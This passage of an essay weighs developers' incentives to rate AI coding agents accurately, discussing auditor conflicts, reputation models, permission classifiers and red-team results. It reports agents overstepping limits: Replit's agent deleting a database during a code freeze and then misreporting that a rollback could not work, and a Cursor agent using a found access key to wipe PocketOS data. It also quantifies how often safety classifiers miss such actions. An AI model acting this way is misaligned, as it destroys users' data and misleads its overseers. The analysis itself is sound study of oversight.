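The plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to about 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

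Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditor. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that rewarding accuracy had its own effect. This comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised one, but it suggests that developers and their evaluators would need more than a change in who pays.

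### Bond ratings

A second test comes from a change in who paid a credit rating agency. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

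The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. If that was a distortion, it was far smaller than the one in Gujarat. Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh before. But the increase was concentrated in the bonds with the most at stake, which is hard to explain as a general improvement in method.

Other revenue from the same client can have a similar effect. Baghai and Becker (2017), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that Indian rating agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that also paid them for other services. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. This finding may be the most useful for AI developers because it suggests they can reduce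 the bias by separating the people who assess an agent from those who sell it.

### How developers differ from auditors

Auditors and rating agencies judge other companies, while a developer judges a product it sells. An auditor in Gujarat lost little when a plant it had passed went on polluting, as long as the regulator didn't find out. If a developer's agent deletes a customer's database, the developer may lose that customer and others who hear about it. In the release model, s was probably close to zero for the auditors and is higher for a developer, which gives the developer more reason to get the verdict right.

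However, a developer has more to gain from a favourable verdict than a Gujarat auditor did. The auditor stood to lose a fee of a few hundred dollars and perhaps some future business, while a developer stands to lose all the extra revenue from unattended work. A developer that judges its own agents is more like a plant auditing itself, which the experiment didn't test.

An outside evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays is the closer parallel to the auditors. Evaluators who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient, or at least to avoid a reputation for being difficult. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they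 assess, much as the central pool did in Gujarat.

Bias would be harder to detect in AI than in pollution audits. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks, so a large and systematic gap between the readings was good evidence of false reporting. An agent's trustworthiness can't be measured in a comparable way. An outside tester might get a worse result than the developer because the developer was biased, or because the two used different tasks. For the same reason, nobody has a good estimate of how strongly profit biases AI developers' judgments. The bond ratings suggest the effect could be modest, and the Gujarat audits suggest it could be very large where few people check the verdicts.

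Accurate verdicts reduce harm only if somebody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the audited plants in the year before the experiment, and it reserved its harshest penalties for pollution readings far above the limit. So the dirtiest plants had good reason to clean up once auditors began reporting their emissions more honestly. An honest report that an agent isn't ready to work alone would have less effect if customers kept buying the agent and no regulator could intervene.

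## The case that customers punish misplaced trust

A developer that overrates its agent may earn more this year, but it risks losing customers when the agent fails them. If enough customers would leave, the developer's long-run revenue depends on the agent deserving their trust, so the developer has a financial reason to judge the agent accurately. In the release model, this corresponds to a large s, the developer's share of the loss.

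The argument is strongest for a company whose value lies mostly in future sales. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion after its latest private funding round. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026, so the valuation is about 30 times annual revenue at that pace. If customers blamed Anthropic for an incident and the valuation fell by 1%, its owners would lose almost $10 billion, more than half of those six months' revenue. But the valuation presumably also assumes very fast growth, and selling more unattended work is one way to achieve it.

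### When reputation keeps a seller honest

Economists had long thought that reputation could keep sellers honest without help from the courts. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when reputation is enough. In their model, nobody enforces promises about quality, buyers can't judge quality before they buy, and managers care only about money. A seller can secretly cut quality and still charge the price of high quality for one period. All buyers then find out and never trust that seller's promises again.

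Let H be the profit per period from keeping quality up, C the one-off profit from cutting it, and r the interest rate per period. (Profit here means revenue above the costs the seller could avoid by leaving the market.) Keeping quality up is worth H/r today, because the profit continues indefinitely. Cutting it is worth C/(1 + r), because the profit arrives once, at the end of the period. Honesty pays when the first sum is larger, which means

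C/H < (1 + r)/r

Suppose an honest vendor earns $10 million a year and the interest rate is 10%. The right-hand side is 11, so cheating pays only if it brings in more than $110 million in the one year before the customers leave. Skimping on safety tests is unlikely to save that much.

However, in the model, sellers stay honest only if their profit margin is large enough. If competition pushes the price down until it only just covers costs, H is zero. The seller then has nothing to lose and always cheats, and buyers who expect this won't pay for high quality. Klein and Leffler's solution is a price premium, which gives the seller future profits worth protecting. Customers' freedom to switch makes their threat to leave credible, but it may also start a price war that leaves developers with less to lose. Anthropic puts its revenue at over twice its spending on computing infrastructure, according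 to Kahn, but it also warns in its filing that it may have to cut token prices.

Costs that a seller can't recover should also encourage honesty. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, and it must pay much of that even if its customers use little. Unless it could resell the capacity, losing customers would hurt it badly. But the same bills make it urgent to sell more now. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic says in its filing. A company worried about next year's payments may care less about its reputation in ten years, which in the model means a higher r. At an interest rate of 50%, the vendor in the example would cheat for a little over three times its usual yearly profit, instead of eleven times.

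Klein and Leffler's seller also knows that it is cheating, whereas a developer that sincerely overrates its agent isn't weighing the two sums. Reputation can still help, since a company with a lot to lose has a reason to test more carefully. Departing customers would eventually correct a company that didn't, but only after somebody had been harmed.

### How easily customers can leave

Business customers can readily punish a provider they stop trusting. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to Kahn, it discloses that much of the company's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that contracts let customers reduce usage or terminate with limited or no notice. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, so a customer that loses confidence can cut its spending immediately.

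A period in the reputation model is the time between one purchase and the next, so a vendor has less time to profit from cheating when customers can leave on short notice. If the customers in the example could leave after a month instead of a year, the vendor would have to make over $100 million from cheating in a single month for cheating to be more profitable than honesty.

Forrester advises businesses to resist long-term contracts and to consider using several models. It also reports that some organisations have already pulled back from Claude Code because of its running costs. They were not responding to a breach of trust, but their decision shows that customers do use their freedom to leave.

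Anthropic would prefer customers to have less freedom to leave. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign non-cancelable, multi-year deals with a minimum spend. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, roughly four months' worth at its pace in the first half of the year, so most of its future revenue still depended on customers choosing to stay. Forrester expects Anthropic to buy its way into other companies' software, so that Claude is in products whose users never chose it. Those users could then stop using Claude only by giving up the whole product.

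Instead of leaving, customers can keep an agent and take away its autonomy, since administrators can disable Claude Code's auto mode or forbid Codex from running without approvals. This is far less trouble than changing supplier, so customers are more likely to do it, but it is a weak deterrent. If the worst a developer expects is to keep the customer but lose the extra revenue from unattended work, it has little reason not to risk offering more autonomy than its agent can be trusted with.

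### What weakens the threat

Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer hears about a broken promise within one period. They acknowledge that sellers gain more from cheating if buyers communicate badly or forget, or if new, uninformed buyers keep arriving. All three conditions seem likely in a market growing as fast as the one for agents.

A small extension of their model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that overrating its agent earns a vendor an extra g a year. Each year there is a chance k that customers find out. When they do, the extra profit stops and a fraction f of the vendor's ordinary business leaves for good. Overrating the agent then pays when

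g > k·f·H/r

The right-hand side is the future business the vendor can expect to lose for each year it takes the risk. For the vendor with $10 million in yearly profit and a 10% interest rate, H/r is $100 million. The other inputs below are invented.

| Yearly chance that customers find out | Share of business that leaves | Extra yearly profit that makes overrating pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | over $100 million |
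| 20% | 50% | over $10 million |
| 5% | 20% | over $1 million |
| 1% | 10% | over $100,000 |

Almost no vendor would cheat under the assumptions in the top row, which are Klein and Leffler's, but under those in the bottom row, a 1% increase in profit would be enough to justify cheating.

Rare harms lower k. If an agent causes a serious loss in one of every 100,000 tasks, and each customer gives it 1,000 tasks a year, about 1% of customers will suffer a loss in a given year. If the agent were five times as dangerous, about 5% would. Very few customers could tell from their own experience which agent they had bought, so they would have to rely on what they heard about other customers' experiences.

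Public records of failures are too patchy for buyers to tell how often agents fail. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera, which sells protection against such failures, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That shows these failures recur, but buyers can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks went well.

The share of business that leaves, f, depends partly on whom customers blame, and they may blame the wrong party. Reports circulated in October 2026 that a rogue AI agent had deleted the edited footage of a Swedish reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, reports that TV4 attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup, and that the show needed a complete re-edit. AI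 was blamed for a human mistake. Customers can at least as easily blame a person for an agent's mistake, because when an agent misuses access that its user carelessly granted, the user looks responsible. The more often customers blame the wrong party, the less a developer gains by being careful.

A business may ignore harm to outsiders when it decides whether to keep using an agent. It will probably drop an agent that deletes the business's data, but it has less reason to drop one whose mistakes mainly harm other people, unless those people complain or sue.

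Leaving a vendor also makes sense only if there is a better one. If rival agents make the same mistakes, the customer pays to switch and gains nothing. Several vendors may build on the same model, so switching vendors doesn't always change the model. Insurers worry that one shared model could cause losses at many companies at once, according to PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* (2026). Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't identify the firm behind a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales. A careless firm then bears only part of the cost of its carelessness.

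### Replit, July 2025

Incidents that affect customers test this argument better than those in developers' own security tests, because customers can leave. The best-known customer incident involved Replit, which sells a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want.

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, was using Replit's AI agent to build a web app around a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* ("When AI deletes your database"), a blog post, reports that Replit hosted both the app and the database and that Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days. He then told the agent to freeze the code. When he returned, it had erased the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

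Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without human approval, and SFist (2025) quotes a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But these were only written instructions, which a model can fail to follow. The agent still had access to the live database, and nothing in the software stopped it from deleting the contents.

Lemkin bore the loss at first. The agent wrongly told him that rolling the database back couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. His lasting loss was therefore mostly time, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund. The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which the press emphasised, is poor evidence of what went wrong, because models don't reliably explain their own behaviour, and particularly because this one had just been wrong about the rollback.

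Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. According to Tom's Hardware, it also set out to make the agent obey the freeze command. Most of these changes limit the damage an agent can do but don't add an approval prompt to each step. Fear of losing customers may therefore lead companies to make agents safer without making them less autonomous.

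Lemkin wrote that he "will never trust @Replit again", as California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports. He was milder with Fortune, calling the episode "good, important steps on a journey", though he thought apps built this way weren't yet ready for many commercial uses.

Replit's sales kept growing after the deletion. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year, rose from $100 million in June 2025 to $150 million in September, according to TechCrunch's *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*. That month, less than two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) announced that it had raised $250 million and introduced a new, more autonomous agent for enterprises. Bowden (2026) reports in *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* that the company raised a further $400 million in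 March 2026 at a valuation of $9 billion. *How Vibe Coding Startup Replit Tripled Its Valuation To 9b* puts its revenue for the whole of 2025 at about $240 million.

Replit might have grown faster without the incident, though nobody has estimated by how much. Customers may also have reasonably decided that a vendor which refunds the victim and fixes the problem deserves another chance. But the incident got a lot of publicity and Replit accepted responsibility, so if customers punished vendors heavily for such failures, its revenue would probably have shown some sign of it.

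### PocketOS, April 2026

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car rental businesses. The agent came from Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted the data. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the deletion led to a 30-hour outage.

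The agent had run into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had told it to delete anything. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access key on the user's machine that gave it full control of the Railway account. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted the volume immediately. Some other details come from the agent's own explanation, which *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises treating with skepticism.

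The loss also affected PocketOS's customers, the rental businesses, which had chosen neither Cursor nor Claude. The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, records "significant data loss", but Railway says it recovered all the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, also announced the recovery in a post that Tom's Hardware quoted.

Several companies could plausibly take the blame. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane accused Cursor of marketing safety that its agents didn't deliver, and called Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they affected every customer with live data on its platform. Railway admitted that its process for creating access keys made it too easy to grant more access than a task needed. It now delays all deletions by 48 hours, and delays the deletion of backups too.

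The best-documented fixes therefore came from Railway, the hosting company, which had neither trained the model nor sold the agent. An administrator's power to switch off autonomy is useful only if it covers the dangerous actions. Railway also lets administrators disable certain actions for other staff, but at the time this covered only two network settings, and disabling them would not have prevented the deletion.

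Crane stayed with Railway, the supplier he had criticised most. Once it had recovered the data, he wrote that he had "always LOVED" its service and proposed working together to improve its tools. There are no published figures on how the incident affected sales at Cursor or Railway. Anthropic's revenue for that half-year was up 1,300% on a year earlier, but a total that large would not reveal one small customer's reaction.

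Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5, while working for a programmer, mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Antipov's lesson for the programmer is that granting unlimited rights is dangerous. A reader who accepts that lesson may restrict an agent's permissions and keep paying for it.

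### Whether spending falls after a failure

No study appears to measure how agent incidents affect a vendor's or developer's revenue. A good one would compare what customers spent after an incident with what similar customers spent without one. Companies that charge for usage already have the billing records for this.

The closest evidence is a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers at large companies by Sinch (2026), which sells communications infrastructure. Of those surveyed, 74% had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that communicates with customers because of what Sinch calls a governance failure. Nearly a third named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, according to CX Dive, and 16% named an inability to work out what had gone wrong.

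The companies don't seem to give up on agents, however. In the same survey, 98% said they were increasing their investment in AI communications, and 62% had agents live. If the 62% and the 74% that had shut down an agent are both shares of the whole sample, at least 36% of the companies had shut one down and still had one running, or about half of those that had ever shut one down.

That could still hurt the vendor whose agent failed, if the money went to a rival. Sinch reports that 86% of companies had evaluated or were evaluating new communications providers, but Sinch is one of the providers they might choose, and evaluating providers is much easier than switching. The survey doesn't record how many companies changed vendor after a failure, or how much they had been paying the old one.

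## The case that automated checks protect better than approval prompts

A customer who loses confidence in an agent can turn its approval prompts back on. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that this often makes the agent less safe as well as slower. People who answer dozens of prompts a day stop reading them and so catch few mistakes, while software can check the hundredth request as closely as the first. If that's right, replacing a person's approval with an automated check barely reduces safety, and the conflict between an agent's value and its safety largely disappears.

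Removing approvals altogether saves the reviewer's time but leaves nobody to catch harmful actions. Replacing them with an automated check also saves that time, and the check may catch more harmful actions than the reviewer did. In the earlier example with $147,000 at stake, approvals that cost $20 of the reviewer's time averted $20 of expected loss. A check that caught 89% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic reports for its own, would avert about $131 and use only a little computation.

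### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because most prompts concern harmless actions and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which can't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it handled.

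Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, so the contrast doesn't show that they should reject more commands.

Surveys offer more direct evidence. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about approving seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to approvals. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the others). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for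 how much people used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how carefully they approve actions. Warning people about the danger may therefore do little to change the habit.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were rushed.

Others get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do; a request to run setup.py, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

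*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited. An agent that asks for approval five times may be safer than one that asks three hundred times, because by the three-hundredth request the reviewer is likely to approve a malicious action along with the routine ones. The safest number of prompts would therefore be below the maximum, even if a reviewer's time cost nothing.

### How auto mode decides

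Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely. It also allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review and undo them with version control. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, almost everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action. The actions it checks include shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

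The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick step alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by the company's employees, and the second step cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the second step raised the share of bad actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history.

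The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The agent's explanations are withheld because they might sway it toward a bad decision, and the files and web pages the agent has read are withheld because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent. Withholding this material can leave the classifier without information it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one, the classifier can't see the search results that show whose job it is.

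The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, using credentials or code that nobody has vouched for, and bypassing review on shared systems. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control instead.

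After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface, it stops because it can't ask anyone.

OpenAI's Auto-review checks only the requests Codex makes to go beyond its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping in a test. Auto mode caught a similar share of real cases, 83%, but synthetic cases may be easier to recognise.

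### Testers and the classifier compared

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published its main evidence that auto mode beats human approval, an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the research vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

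Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of fatigue. But even early on, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of their failure to catch them.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

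However, the testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects and a dangerous command in a test environment could do them little harm. A developer whose live database was at risk would probably check commands more carefully. Anthropic also reported only how many dangerous commands auto mode blocked, not how many safe ones it blocked by mistake, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

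People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of these. But the prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of them described something the assistant shouldn't do, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary coding work. A developer's catch rate on a real project could be well above 13.6%, but neither study measured it.

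Yan's results also suggest that an automated check protects better when it blocks actions than when it refers them to a person. In another group, a model screened the actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. They were no more careful than the people who answered all 18 prompts, though 18 may be too few for fatigue to matter.

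### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. It rated 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, where "serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

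The gap could arise solely because flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they flag 1,000 auto mode sessions in total but only 381 manual ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic would need to publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode to rule this out.

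Users also choose their mode. Some, like Kunsman at Gusto, go back to manual approval when the work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions probably run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and makes their lower rate more impressive.

### The tests Anthropic commissioned

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the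 examples Anthropic had been given.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot meant to develop a testing method. Apollo has competing interests in the results. Anthropic was its client, but Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live* advertises its own monitor for Claude Code and Codex, which gives Apollo a reason to find weaknesses in Anthropic's.

In the other commissioned test, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. The ten repeats of a scenario aren't independent, so the test is closer to 72 trials than to 720. Even with no successes in 72 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

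The result provides very little evidence about auto mode itself, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all the attacks without the classifier. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger measurable difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded with Codex's approvals off. The gap between the two products is therefore mostly due to the underlying models.

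The test was fair in some respects. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser tools and ran OpenAI's model at its highest reasoning effort. It had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were new to every model in the comparison. But the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time.

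Anthropic chose what to measure in all of these comparisons, and it sells the product that won them. It has published some unflattering figures, including the 17% miss rate, but auto mode has done much worse in tests that other people designed.

### When the request is ambiguous

The least favourable result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode in the spring on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computing cluster or deleting unused files. A user might ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when the cluster also held similar jobs for other tickets. The researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to act on.

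The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected targets that were off limits. Auto mode let 115 of those through, or 81%. In 51 of these cases, the agent had edited a file, which the classifier never checks. For example, when the usual command was unavailable, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the stored items instead. This gap exists partly because the test kept such records inside the project folder. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine, and it blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

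Ji and colleagues say that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their test around the hardest cases. Their test also differs from the experiment with paid testers, who saw commands that were clearly dangerous. Cancelling a job looks ordinary and is wrong only if the job belongs to somebody else. Ji and colleagues had no human reviewers for comparison, so their result doesn't show that people would do better. But a user often knows which jobs are theirs, and the classifier may not have that information. If approval prompts have an advantage anywhere, it's probably in cases like these, provided the user reads the prompts.

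In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on newer products in November. The checkers missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code, another coding agent. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating the limits, for instance that the agent could delete only the user's own files for one component. The checkers judged the recorded actions again, with and without that sentence.

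| Product | Unauthorised actions missed, original request | Missed with limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Blocked with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The checkers' main problem was therefore missing information. Giving Codex and Qwen Code a stronger checking model didn't reduce their misses. Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer also approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised, apparently because it predicted they would do little damage.

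Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the agents attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs. The researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so real users would probably write less complete ones. Even so, one careful instruction at the start may protect better than a checker or a person inferring the limits later.

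Automated checks can also miss harm that the command doesn't reveal. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. The researchers used another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design rather than the product Anthropic sells. They then replaced the classifier with a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, checks what changed and undoes the command if the change is harmful. Harm fell to 6.9%. A person who sees only the text of the command can miss the same harm as auto mode, so these results support a different automated check more than they support approval prompts.

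### Better prompts

Anthropic compared auto mode with ordinary permission prompts, which may be easy to improve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions when shown a conventional prompt, but 24.2% when the prompt quoted the user's original restriction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, since a plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The remaining difference between the log and the explanatory prompt could be chance.

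People took longer to answer the better prompt (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and rejected slightly more legitimate actions. That time matters less if the agent asks rarely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code can act freely inside a sandbox. In the example with 20 prompts, about three would remain. If each took 33 seconds, the approvals would cost less than $2 instead of $20.

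Automated checks aren't the only way to ease the conflict between safety and value, but an agent that works overnight needs either an automated check or a sandbox strict enough that it never has to ask for approval.

For supervised work, the choice between an automated check and human approval depends on what share of harmful actions the check misses. If the check catches 89%, even a perfect human reviewer would catch only 11 percentage points more. With the original $20 of approvals and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful action, replacing the check with that reviewer pays only when more than about $182,000 is at stake. If the check catches 19%, as in Ji and colleagues' test, the threshold falls to about $25,000.

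### Whether oversight fell or changed form

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is a fair description for Codex. In OpenAI's snapshot, the same 720 actions would have needed approval either way, and the sandbox was no looser. A person would have seen all 720 under manual approval but saw only 3 under Auto-review, so human oversight of individual actions almost disappeared even though the same number of actions were checked.

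Claude Code's auto mode changes which actions are reviewed as well as who reviews them. It allows edits to project files without any check, whereas manual mode asks about them. But it also suspends rules that let the agent run any code in a language such as Python, so the classifier examines commands that used to go through automatically. Whether oversight falls therefore depends on what the user was doing before. It rises for the quarter of interactive sessions that used to start with permission checks bypassed. An automated check replaces very little human judgement for users who approved prompts without reading them, but Anthropic itself calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt.

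People can still state limits in the request, approve a plan or review the finished code, but some lose control over the checking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated prompts, an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over. Claude Code's users can adjust what its classifier trusts and blocks, but Anthropic supplies the rest of the classifier's instructions and the model that the classifier checks.

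## Whether pricing ties revenue to the absence of a human

An automated check lets an agent keep working when nobody is there to approve its actions, but the seller earns more from this only under some contracts. When the agent finishes one more task without a person, outcome pricing usually adds a fixed sum to the seller's revenue, and usage pricing adds an amount that depends on the computation. Under seat pricing, revenue stays the same or falls.

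### What customer service vendors charge for

The clearest examples of outcome pricing come from customer service. The absent human there is the employee who would otherwise take over the conversation, not someone who approves each action.

Fin, an agent from the company of the same name (formerly Intercom), costs $0.99 per resolution, with at most one charge per conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help.

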